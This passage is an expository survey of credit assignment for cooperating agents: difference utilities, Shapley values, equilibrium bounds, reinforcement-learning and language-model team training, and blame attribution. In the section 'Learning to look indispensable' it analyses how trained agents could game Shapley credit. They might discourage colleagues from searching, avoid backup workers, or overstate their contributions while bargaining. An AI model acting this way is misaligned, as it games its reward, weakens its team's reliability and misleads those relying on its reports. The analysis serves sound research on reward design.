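Engineers who build groups of artificial agents face the same problem, but they can choose what each agent maximises. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) considers systems such as satellite constellations and communication networks, where no central controller can direct every part. A world utility rates the behaviour of the whole system. Each agent learns to maximise its own private utility, and the designer has to choose the private utilities so that the agents' efforts also raise the world utility.

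One solution is difference utility, the total outcome minus the outcome had this agent done its baseline action. If a is the list of everyone's actions and G the world utility, agent i receives

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a with i's action replaced by its baseline).

The second term doesn't depend on what i actually does, so if i changes its action while the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. At an optimum of G, no agent can raise G by changing only its own action, so none can raise its own utility that way either, and every optimum is therefore an equilibrium. If the baseline action is an absent agent's behaviour, Dᵢ is i's counterfactual contribution under actual-policy worth.

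*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a system factored if no agent can raise its private utility in a way that lowers the world utility, G. The argument above works for any subtracted term that depends only on the other agents' moves, and *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines difference utility to allow any such term. The designer can therefore pick any baseline action, or subtract nothing and give every agent G. The choice affects how easily agents learn, but not which combinations of actions are equilibria.

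For the same reason, a better baseline can't remove bad equilibria. In the original example, Alice and Bob can get stuck at 15, because they would both have to switch to reach the best total. Agents that are substitutes can get stuck too. Suppose either Alice or Bob can do job X, which is worth 10 whether one or both do it. Alice can instead do Y, worth 9, and Bob can instead do Z, worth 1. If Alice does X and Bob does Z, the total is 11. Alice would lose 1 by switching to Y, and Bob would add nothing by switching to X, so neither switches. The best total is 19, with Alice on Y and Bob on X.

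Shapley maximisers escape this trap. Bob would get 5 for sharing X, so he switches to it. This cuts Alice's share of X to 5, so she moves to Y for 9, and the total rises to 19.

### What Shapley maximisers maximise together

In a group of Shapley maximisers, every selfish improvement raises Hart and Mas-Colell's potential, which is not the same as the total. This potential falls by an agent's Shapley value when that agent leaves the group. Under actual-policy worth with a fixed baseline, an agent's choice doesn't affect the potential of the group without it, so any change in its Shapley value equals the change in the whole group's potential. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so at least one combination has the highest potential. No agent can gain by changing only its own action from that combination, so a pure equilibrium always exists.

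The surpluses from the uniqueness proof show how the potential differs from the total:

total = Σ (surplus of S),

potential = Σ (surplus of S)/s,

where s is the number of agents in S. The potential counts only half of a pair's surplus and a third of a trio's. For complements, these surpluses can be large and positive, and Shapley maximisers give them too little weight. For substitutes, a pair's surplus is negative, and Shapley maximisers give too little weight to the duplication.

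As an example of substitutes, suppose either of two agents can do a job worth 12, and each has another job worth 5 that only it can do. The table compares this with Alice and Bob's joint project worth 18.

| Example | Actions | Total | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project worth 18 | Both join | 18 | 9 |
| Joint project worth 18 | Both work separately | 15 | 15 |
| Shared job worth 12 | Both do it | 12 | 18 |
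| Shared job worth 12 | One does it, the other does its own job | 17 | 17 |

In both examples, the agents end up in the outcome with the higher potential and the lower total. The two who share the job get 6 each, so neither will leave for 5. Counterfactual maximisers would split up, because the second agent adds 0 by sharing the job and 5 by leaving.

### How much can the group lose?

If the agents are substitutes, the damage is limited. Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that every equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible total if four conditions hold. The conditions are that extra activity never reduces the total, each action adds less when others are already under way, each agent's utility is at least its counterfactual contribution, and the utilities add up to no more than the total. Difference utility meets the last two conditions when agents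 are substitutes. So does the Shapley value, since a substitute's Shapley value is never below its counterfactual contribution.

Suppose the agents are in an equilibrium with total E, and the best possible total is O. The proof goes as follows:

1. Imagine that every agent continues what it is doing and also performs its action from the optimum. The result is worth at least O.
2. Add these optimal actions one at a time. Each adds at most what it would contribute if that agent switched to it and everyone else carried on as before.
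3. This contribution is at most the agent's utility after switching. Its utility after switching is at most its present utility, because nobody can gain by switching alone.
4. The present utilities add up to at most E, so the optimal actions together add at most E. O is therefore at most E + E.

For the Shapley value, the bound of one half can't be improved in general. Suppose ten agents can all do a job that is worth 100 however many of them do it, and each also has a job of its own worth 9. An agent's share of the big job is always at least 10, so all ten do it and the total is 100. If nine of them did their own jobs instead, the total would be 181. With more agents and correspondingly smaller private jobs, the ratio of the actual total to the best possible total tends to one half. Since this is the only equilibrium, better communication would not help agents that keep maximising their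 own shares.

Complements have no such guarantee. If a joint project is worth 1,000 and two separate ones are worth 1 each, both agents may work separately for a total of 2, because neither gains by joining alone. This is an equilibrium under either utility. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) describes games with complementary skills in which the ratio of the best total to the worst equilibrium has no upper limit. The paper still gives a bound for strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can all gain by switching together. In the example, the two agents would switch together to the joint project. They would not in the game with 18 and 15, because Alice prefers her own project even when Bob is willing to join.

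### Exact totals or the best equilibrium

*Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) studies how to assign utilities to agents who divide resources among themselves, so that equilibria exist and are efficient. *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* (Marden and Roughgarden) reports that Shapley utilities often achieve both aims, with nearly optimal efficiency. Shapley utilities also add up to exactly the value the group produces. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) reports that no other rule does this in its setting, where an agent's share depends only on how many agents chose the same resource.

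In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) study games in which agents choose resources, each resource produces value depending on which agents chose it, and a designer's rule divides that value among them. They prove that a rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in all such games only if it is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value. Such a rule divides each group's surplus in proportion to fixed weights, and it may also give some agents priority over others. The rule can apply this division to a value function other than the real one, unless the payments must add up to the real value.

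Difference utility is one of these rules. It is the ordinary Shapley value of a game in which each group's surplus is multiplied by the group's size. In the programming team, the surpluses of 30, 30, 20 and 10 become 30, 60, 40 and 30. The Shapley values of this new game are 40, 90 and 30, which are the team members' counterfactual contributions.

Weights can fix a particular case. If Alice has twice Bob's weight, she gets 12 and he gets 6 from the joint project worth 18, and neither wants to leave. But the weights must stay the same in every game. If Bob is the one with an alternative worth 10 next time, he will leave, because his share is only 6. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a result that, whatever the weights, there are games of substitutes in which even the best equilibrium has only half the optimal total.

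A designer therefore has to choose between utilities that add up to the total and a guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. When the agents are programs with one owner, the utilities are only numbers inside the software, so they don't have to add up to the total. Difference utility is then the safer choice. It also takes less computation, since it needs two values of G per agent instead of one for every coalition. However, *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that its worst-case efficiency is no better than that of giving every agent the total, and shows how to compute utilities with the best worst-case guarantee for a given class of games.

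### Paying independent contributors from a fixed budget

Independent contributors need real money, and the payer may not know their costs. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, consider a platform with a budget B, such as a video site that pays creators. Each creator knows its own cost and decides whether to take part. The platform sees who takes part and what they are worth together, v(S), with creators as substitutes. It can divide the budget in proportion to Shapley values, so that creator i gets

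B × φᵢ(S)/v(S),

or it can replace φᵢ(S) with i's counterfactual contribution to S and keep whatever is left.

Anagnostides and colleagues found that the Shapley payments may have no pure equilibrium, even when every creator's cost is small compared with the budget. In such cases, some creator always wants to join or leave. The earlier guarantee still holds, because it was for agents that maximise the Shapley value itself. Here a creator's payment depends on its Shapley value as a fraction of v(S), and joining changes both.

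The payments based on counterfactual contributions always have a pure equilibrium as long as every cost is below the budget. A creator gains by joining S exactly when its joining increases

v(S) × Π (1 − cⱼ/B),

where the product runs over the participants and cⱼ is the cost of creator j. Every profitable move raises this quantity, so the moves must eventually stop. If no creator's cost is more than a fraction λ of the budget, the equilibrium value is at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best the budget could buy with full knowledge of the costs. For λ = 0.1, this is 47 per cent. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half, even when the creators' values simply add up.

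A rule with a better worst-case guarantee can still do worse in some cases. Suppose two creators are worth 10 each alone and 15 together, the budget is 100, and each has a cost of 40. Under the counterfactual rule, one creator alone gets the full 100, but if both take part, each gets 100 × 5/15, or about 33, so the second creator stays out and the platform gets 10. Under the Shapley rule, each would get 50, so both take part and the platform gets 15.

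## Shapley values as rewards for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns which actions raise its utility by trying them, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A cooperative team often receives a single reward, but the training method has to adjust every agent's policy. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each agent contributed to that reward.

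Suppose ten warehouse robots share a reward equal to their total deliveries. In each trial, every robot changes its driving in a way that is equally likely to raise or lower the total by 1. One robot's change accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the reward, so the total can fall even when that robot's change was good. The number of trials a robot needs to tell good changes from bad ones grows roughly in proportion to team size.

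Both difference utility and the Shapley value remove this noise. Since these robots' changes do not affect one another, each robot's reward under either measure is exactly its own effect.

### Asking a critic about missing agents

Running the team again without some of its members for every update would be slow. Shapley methods therefore usually train a critic, a second model that predicts the team's future reward from the current situation and the agents' actions. A typical method works as follows:

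1. The agents act together, and the method records the situations, actions and team rewards.
2. The critic learns to predict the rewards from these records.
3. The method estimates each agent's Shapley value by sampling joining orders, with the critic supplying the coalition worths.
4. It adjusts each agent's policy to favour actions with a high estimated share.

The records come from full teams, but the third step concerns partial teams. The main methods from 2018 to 2021 handled this mismatch in different ways.

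COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), never removes an agent. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward when the agents take the joint action a in situation s. Agent i's credit is

Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) × Q(s, a with i's action replaced by b),

where the sum runs over i's possible actions b, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that its policy chooses b. This is a difference utility whose baseline is the agent's own average behaviour. The critic only has to judge other actions that the agent might have taken. In StarCraft battles, COMA did better on average than similar methods without this baseline.

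The Shapley Q-value, which Jianhong Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates each agent's share of the team's reward from its contributions to coalitions. Its critic receives zeros in place of the actions of agents outside the coalition. Training fits only the sum of the estimated shares to the team's reward, so nothing checks the estimate for any single coalition. The method learned faster than COMA and several other methods on navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. SHAQ (2021) learns a value for each agent and a correction that depends on sampled coalitions, and again fits the total. In the reported pursuit and StarCraft experiments, it performed better than earlier ways of splitting a team's value.

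*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a central critic to estimate the value of sampled coalitions, then trains each agent on the resulting estimate of its Shapley value. It reports gains over existing cooperative methods in StarCraft II, with the largest margins in the hardest scenarios. The critic's estimates for partial teams could still be inaccurate, because a reward can speed up learning without being an accurate Shapley value.

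### When the critic is wrong

In the programming team, suppose the critic estimates the coder's solo worth at 60 instead of 30 but gets every other coalition right. The coder's estimated share rises by 10, and the planner's and the tester's each fall by 5. The shares still add up to 90, so checking the total would not reveal the error. The counterfactual contributions stay correct because they do not use the coder's solo worth.

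Other errors distort counterfactual contributions more than Shapley values. Suppose there are three agents and the critic overestimates every coalition, including the empty one, by 9, but gets the full team right. Each counterfactual contribution then falls by 9, while each Shapley value falls by 3, because the errors cancel except when the agent joins last. In general, if every estimated worth is within e of the truth, either measure can be wrong by up to 2e. The Shapley value averages over more coalitions, but many of them are small teams, which least resemble the training data.

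### A proposal for language-model teams

Language models make the problem harder because their actions are long texts that rarely repeat. However, they make it easier to simulate an agent's absence, because a program can rerun a conversation without that agent.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, first released in November 2025, describes how to turn a team's score into training signals for individual messages. Its running example has a planner, an analyst and a database agent that writes queries. To value a coalition, the method replays the original run up to the first turn of an agent outside the coalition. From there, the coalition's members write new messages and the other agents follow a baseline policy. With three agents, exact Shapley values require up to seven more runs per question.

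The method then divides each agent's share among its messages. A judge, usually another language model, labels a message +1 if it moves the agent further in the direction of its overall contribution, −1 if it moves the agent in the opposite direction and 0 if it does neither. If an agent's share is negative, the method therefore penalises the messages labelled +1.

Failed runs need separate treatment. They score 0, so if every smaller coalition also fails, every Shapley value is 0 and the agents learn nothing. For these runs, the method looks for the first error and then builds preferences that penalise harmful steps and favour attempts to repair them. The paper proves that its signals stay within bounds and preserve the total credit. It includes no experiments, so it is not known whether the signals improve a team.

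### SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a related method called SHARP. One Qwen3-8B model plays both a planner, which breaks a question into subtasks, and the workers that search the web or run code. A worker's credit is 1 if masking its output turns the team's right answer wrong, −1 if masking it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The planner's credit is a multiple λ of its workers' average credit, counting negative credits as 0. Each agent's reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls.

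A worker's credit is its counterfactual contribution, although the paper calls these credits Shapley-based. With four workers, SHARP makes four extra evaluations per run, whereas computing exact Shapley values for the workers, with the planner always present, would require evaluating all 16 coalitions of workers.

Training used 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require several facts to answer. The main comparison is MATPO, which trains a similar team but gives every agent the team's result as its reward.

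| Test | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The paper's main reported gain, 14.05 per cent over multi-agent systems, is measured against the average of four systems, one of them untrained. The gain over MATPO is 5.7 per cent. On MuSiQue, that is seven or eight questions out of 200, which is about the same as the standard error of a single score (about 3.5 points). The improvement on all four tests is encouraging, but each gain is small.

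Crediting only the planner raised the MuSiQue score from 47.00 to 47.60, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00. Most of the gain appeared only when both received credit. The masked runs almost doubled the training time per batch, from about 684 to 1,345 seconds, although the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

### Shapley credit for shared findings

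He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, used full Shapley values. In their task, a group searches software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. The group's answer consists of every pair that any member claims, and a coalition's worth is the score of its members' combined claims. The method can therefore value all 15 non-empty coalitions of four agents without calling the models again.

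This shortcut deletes a missing member's claims but keeps whatever the others learned from its messages. He and colleagues compensate by passing half of each member's positive share to the members whose messages it cites. This rewards useful messages, but it gives members a reason not to cite them. To get each member's final reward, they multiply its adjusted share by the number of members, then add three quarters of the result to a quarter of the team's score.

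The score is F1, which combines precision (the proportion of claims that are correct) with recall (the proportion of contradictions found). He and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B in groups of four for 40 steps, then tested them on 16 new collections of documents. The table gives percentages.

| Training reward | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents | Precision, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
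| None (untrained) | 10.5 | 33.3 | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Own success | 7.7 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Imitation of successful runs | 12.3 | 30.9 | 16.3 | 22.7 |
| Training one member only | 8.4 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 30.2 |
| Team reward | 10.9 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Shapley credit | 15.9 | 58.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 |

Shapley credit performed best at both group sizes, but its F1 advantage over the untrained group shrank from 5.4 points with four agents to 0.6 points with eight.

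Rewarding each agent's own success did worst because it encourages doubtful claims. If a group has made r claims, h of them correct, and there are t contradictions to find, its F1 is 2h/(r + t). A further claim that is correct with probability q raises the expected F1 only if

q > h/(r + t),

which is half the current F1. Suppose there are 20 contradictions and the group has made 10 claims, 3 of them correct. A new claim then helps the group only if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. A member with 2 claims, 1 of them correct, raises its own F1 with any claim above 4.5 per cent. It will therefore add a claim with a 7 per cent chance, which lowers the group's expected score.

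He and colleagues also use this result to explain the team reward's low precision, but the team reward is the group's own F1, so it sets the right threshold. In groups of four, the team reward halved precision but still raised F1 slightly, because recall rose from 6.2 to 8.3 per cent. The low threshold allows this trade of precision for recall.

### Do the Shapley weights matter?

The gains in these experiments could come just from giving each agent its own credit, not from the Shapley weights. SHARP does not use those weights. He et al. do, but they did not compare the weights with counterfactual contributions in the table above, and their method also includes citations and a team reward.

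An example from He and colleagues shows how the credits differ within one run. The group has four contradictions to find. This time each correct claim adds 0.25 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.0625, and the group scores 0.25. He and colleagues give the credits for own success, team reward and the Shapley value, and the counterfactual contributions can be calculated from the same claims.

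| Member's claims | Own success | Team reward | Counterfactual contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| One correct but duplicated, one wrong | 0.188 | 0.250 | −0.063 | 0.063 |
| Three wrong | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

The first two members both found the same contradiction. As with Newton and Leibniz, the Shapley value splits the credit for it between them, while counterfactual contributions give neither of them credit for it. The second member's credit is therefore positive under the Shapley value and negative under counterfactual contributions. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which every agent has a clone. All the counterfactual contributions are then zero.

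Duplicates need not reduce the credit to zero. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) divides credit among repeated attempts by one model. It values a group of m identical attempts at log(1 + cm), where c measures the size of one attempt's contribution. With c = 1 and eight identical attempts, each has a Shapley value of about 0.27 and a counterfactual contribution of about 0.12.

Whether duplicates deserve credit depends on the aim. A team that wants its members to search in different places has a reason to give no credit for repeating a finding, but this may also teach all of them to stop reporting something true. He and colleagues write that splitting the credit for shared findings removes the incentive to copy, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* claims that duplicated work earns almost nothing. Both claims are too strong for the Shapley value, since a member who copies one colleague's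 correct finding gets half of that finding's value.

The team reward can also work well when only one agent is learning. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, trained Qwen 3.6 27B alongside three fixed models. They started from the trained model's counterfactual contribution, which they treat as an estimate of its Shapley value. Their training method compares several runs on the same question and rewards each run by its distance from the average. If Rⱼ is the team's score in run j, R̄ is the average score and b is what the other models would score alone, the signal is

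(Rⱼ − b) − (R̄ − b) = Rⱼ − R̄.

The term b cancels, leaving the ordinary team reward, so the method never has to run the team without the trained model. Training on this reward produced the best collaborator in 21 of 24 combinations of task and collaboration method, with average gains of 4.0 to 5.4 points. Training on solo success sometimes improved the model's performance alone but worsened the team's.

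In SHARP, by contrast, the planner and the other workers are learning too. The term that SHARP subtracts varies from run to run, so it does not cancel, and it can remove some of the noise that these other agents cause. This would explain a gain over the team reward even if the Shapley weights contributed nothing.

The weights do change what an agent learns to do. An agent's policy affects only the coalitions that contain it, so training on its Shapley value means raising

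Σ w(S) × v(S ∪ {i}),

where the sum runs over coalitions without i and w(S) is the Shapley weight. In a team of three, only a third of the weight falls on the full team. In the programming team, the coder's present policy gives 30/3 + 60/6 + 50/6 + 90/3 = 58.33. Suppose the coder could specialise in working with both colleagues, so that it produces nothing alone, 50 with the planner, 40 with the tester and 100 with both. This gives 48.33, so the coder would not specialise, although the full team would produce 10 more.

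The same formula makes it harder to attribute He and colleagues' precision gain to the weights. Small coalitions usually have a lower F1 than the full group, and a lower F1 makes it worthwhile to add doubtful claims. The weights should therefore encourage more such claims than the team reward does. Less noise is a more likely reason for the higher precision. Their task would allow a direct test, because Shapley, Banzhaf and counterfactual credits can all be computed from one set of runs without extra model calls.

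### Learning to look indispensable

An agent can raise its credit by making the team depend on it. Suppose workers A and B can each find an answer worth 1. If both report it, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose A tells the planner that B need not search, so only A reports the answer. If the evaluator deletes A's report and keeps the rest of the record, the answer disappears. A's Shapley value therefore rises to 1, even though the team's result is still worth 1.

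A fresh run without A would let B search, and A's share would return to 1/2. The replay in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* would correct A's share in this way, unless B has searched so rarely in training that it never learned how. In this example A's share can double while the total stays the same, so the paper's argument that an agent cannot raise its share by sabotaging others, because sabotage reduces the total, does not apply.

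SHARP also gives a planner an incentive to avoid backup workers. Suppose one worker finds the answer 80 per cent of the time, and the team fails without it. Adding a second, independent worker would raise the success rate to 96 per cent. But masking a worker would then change the answer only if the other had failed, so the average credit per worker would fall from 0.8 to 0.16. Ignoring tool calls, the planner's expected reward is 0.72 + 0.72λ with one worker and 0.864 + 0.144λ with two. One worker therefore gives the higher reward whenever λ is above 0.25, although the team fails five times as often. In SHARP's tests, the share of worker calls with positive credit rose from 11.03 to 12.96 per cent, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. Better delegation could explain these changes, but so could the loss of useful backups. Disabling a worker after training and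 measuring the drop in accuracy would help distinguish the two.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) prompts self-interested language-model agents to reason about their contributions and then bargain over payments. It reports more cooperation and fairer rewards in social dilemmas and software projects. But an agent that estimates contributions while bargaining has an incentive to overstate its own.

Even with correct coalition worths, an agent can gain by relying less on others, as Alice did when she left the joint project worth 18. Suppose a coding agent can use a colleague's library to make a product worth 100 and get half of that, or write everything itself and make a product worth 60. It learns to ignore the library because it gets 60 instead of 50 by working alone.

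*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that this problem is general. It considers a creator who can reach a result by several routes. A credit rule that is efficient and additive, and that gives nothing to agents who contribute to no route, must ignore the routes the creator did not take. For some sets of routes, every such rule gives the creator the most credit for taking the worst route, which can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best.

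They show that dropping additivity allows a rule with better incentives, such as dividing the product equally among everyone who could contribute to at least one route. The coding agent then gets 50 for using the library and 30 for working alone. But this rule gives minor and major contributors the same share.

Mixing in the team reward also helps. In a team of two, suppose each agent's reward is λ times the total plus (1 − λ) times twice its Shapley value. This is the formula of He and colleagues, leaving out citations. The coding agent earns 100 for any λ if it uses the library and 120 − 60λ if it works alone, so it uses the library only if λ is above one third. At the 0.25 that He and colleagues chose, it would still work alone.

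## Dividing responsibility for harm among agents

Rewards shape what agents do next, but after an accident people also ask who was responsible. The accident is a single event, so the agents' average performance may not answer that question. The agents acted in sequence and reacted to one another, so a different early action would have changed the later ones. And people usually blame an agent less for harm it could not have foreseen.

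Suppose agents A and B each store half of a backup, and the data is useless without both halves. Both delete their halves, and the owner loses data worth 100. As with Newton and Leibniz, each agent's counterfactual contribution is 0, but the Shapley value assigns each agent responsibility for half the loss, or 50.

### Blame as avoidable loss

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define blame as a share of the loss that a team could have avoided. Their agents share a reward and act over a series of steps. If J is the total reward that a joint policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less, the avoidable loss is

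Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual joint policy).

A coalition S also has an avoidable loss, Δ(S), which is what its members could have gained by switching to their best policies while everyone else kept their actual policies. An agent's blame is its Shapley value in the game where each coalition S is worth Δ(S). An agent therefore joins a coalition by correcting its behaviour, and its baseline is what it actually did.

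Suppose A and B each stored half of some data, and losing the data is a harm of 100. Neither could have saved the data alone, but together they could, so the Shapley value assigns 50 to each. If each had stored a complete copy, either could have saved the data alone, and the Shapley value would still assign 50 to each. Under a simpler rule, each agent is responsible for the loss it could have avoided alone. That rule assigns no responsibility when each agent stored half, and 100 to each, or 200 in total, when each stored a complete copy.

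Young's theorem applies to blame as well as credit, but the Shapley value fails two other properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues consider desirable. The first is that no group should get more blame than the loss it could have avoided by itself. The Shapley value violates this when it assigns A a blame of 50, since A could have avoided none of the loss alone. The second, performance monotonicity, is that an agent's blame should not rise if it switches to a policy that does at least as well as its old one alongside the others' actual policies.

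The second property can fail. Suppose A sorts parcels carelessly, and B can either load them directly or check them first. The team scores 4 if B loads directly and 6 if B checks. If A had been careful, the team would have scored 12 if B loaded directly but only 7 if B checked, because checking takes time.

| B's policy | Score | Avoidable loss | Shapley blame for A and B | Loss each could have avoided alone |
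|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load directly | 4 | 8 | 7 and 1 | 8 and 2 |
| Check first | 6 | 6 | 3.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 0 |

Checking is B's best response to a careless partner, yet it raises B's blame from 1 to 2.5. This is because the Shapley value also depends on how B's policy would have performed with a careful partner, and checking performs badly in that case.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can be efficient, symmetric and performance-monotonic while also giving no blame to agents who could not have helped. Suppose, in the example of the half copies, that A deletes its half and B keeps its own. Only A needed to act differently, so B gets 0. If B deletes its half too, symmetry and efficiency give each agent 50. But the data is lost in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires B's blame to be the same in both.

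How serious this failure is depends on the purpose of assigning blame. In training, blaming B for checking parcels would teach it a worse policy. After a loss, however, excusing B because A had already ruined the backup would also mean excusing A because B had done the same.

### A rule that assigns less blame

As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation. They call an agent pivotal if correcting its behaviour would have helped at least one coalition. The rule divides each non-empty coalition's avoidable loss equally among its pivotal members, adds up each agent's shares, and divides each sum by 2ⁿ − 1, the number of non-empty coalitions. Total blame is therefore the average of Δ(S) instead of the full Δ. Performance monotonicity holds as long as the set of pivotal agents stays the same. In the parcel example, checking lowers B's blame from 2 to 1.

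In one of their experiments, four agents always choose the upper path through a graph, although the team is rewarded only if at least m of them choose the lower one. We can calculate the total blame, as a fraction of the avoidable loss, from the definitions.

| Agents needed (m) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Avoidable alone | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
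| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 |

Average participation accounts for less of the loss as the task requires more coordination. When all four agents had to change, it left 93 per cent of the loss unassigned.

In a second experiment, one agent steers across a grid and makes mistakes, while another can override it for a penalty. The second agent plans using a model of the first. Under average participation, the second agent's blame was lowest when this model was correct, but under the Shapley value it was not.

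The evaluator may also be unsure what the agents' policies were. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose Blackstone consistency, which requires that an agent never get more blame because the evaluator is uncertain. It is named after the jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. To satisfy it, the evaluator gives each agent the lowest blame that any plausible set of policies implies. If we don't know whether B checked the parcels, A gets 3.5 and B gets 1. The total of 4.5 is less than the avoidable loss in either case. In the experiments, using a single best estimate of the policies typically blamed agents too much, while the cautious method assigned less blame as uncertainty grew.

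### Intention, knowledge and duty

Suppose A deleted its half of the backup to destroy the data, while B was clearing old files on its owner's instructions. Each agent's share of the blame under the Shapley value is still 50, because it depends only on how much harm each group of agents could have avoided. The main objection to dividing blame this way is that it ignores why each agent acted. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept that their approach is consequentialist and that one could instead judge agents by whether they followed a set of rules.

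Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern offer a partial reply in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which extends a definition of blameworthiness based on an agent's beliefs to groups that could have cooperated. According to Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to distribute the blame. Methods of this type first identify where a different action would probably have prevented the failure, then assess how far each agent could or should have predicted this.

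Suppose A knew what its files were for, but B had evidence for only a 10 per cent chance that its files belonged to a backup. If we multiply each agent's share by the probability its evidence supported, A keeps its 50 and B's blame falls to 5. That leaves 45 assigned to nobody. We could add it to A's share, but then A's blame would depend on how little B knew.

The word "should" implies a duty. If only B's actual beliefs counted, B could avoid blame by never checking what it deletes, a problem that also arises when we average credit over an agent's own information. The evaluator therefore has to decide what B's role required it to find out.

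Intention has to be judged separately from blame. Suppose B had no choice but to delete its files. Then nobody could have saved the data, so the avoidable loss is 0 and A gets no blame, even though it deliberately tried to destroy the data. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness, and an evaluator might want to use both in a case like this.

### Which actions caused the outcome

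The avoidable loss measures how policies perform on average. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) instead start from one recorded sequence of actions and ask which of those actions caused the outcome. In these decision processes, each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions based on what it has seen.

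Under the simplest test of causation, a set of actions caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without them. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have done so at the next opportunity if the water had still been clean. Preventing only the first poisoning does not save the victim. We have to prevent both, so under this test the causes are poisoning the water the first time and leaving it alone the second time. It is absurd to call leaving the water alone a cause, since the assassin did so only because it was already poisoned.

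A well-known definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl avoids this by letting us hold other actions fixed at what actually happened. But it fails when agents react to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

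Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. They compare what each agent knew when it acted with what it would have known in the changed sequence. If the agent's knowledge is the same in both, its action is part of the cause. If it differs, the action is only a contingency, meaning a condition needed for the change to prevent the outcome. Under this definition, the second chance to poison the water becomes a contingency, and the bodyguard is no longer a cause.

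An earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern uses causes to assign each agent a degree of responsibility. For each cause, let k be the number of actions in the cause and its contingencies, and let m be the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. The agent's degree is the largest m/k over all the causes. For the half copies, each agent has a degree of 1/2. For the complete copies, each deletion is a cause by itself, so each agent has a degree of 1. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes the two cases, but the degrees need not add up to 1.

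The measure also assigns less responsibility to persistent wrongdoers. An assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because the second attempt adds a contingency, while one who would have given up has a degree of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of k. They also take a weighted average over all the causes, including those in which the agent has no part. With equal weights, the average gives each agent 1/2 for either type of copy, as the Shapley value does.

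The researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes, with 50 games for each of five deck sizes. In half of the games where the team under study took 12 actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two actions as causes. Correcting such errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 per cent in the worst games, depending on the measure. The choice of definition therefore matters a great deal, but the researchers judged errors by their own criteria and did not compare the results with human judgements.

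### Following one action through later agents

An early mistake often causes harm through other agents' reactions. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends treatments, which the clinician can override. In one case where treatment failed, the clinician had accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success.

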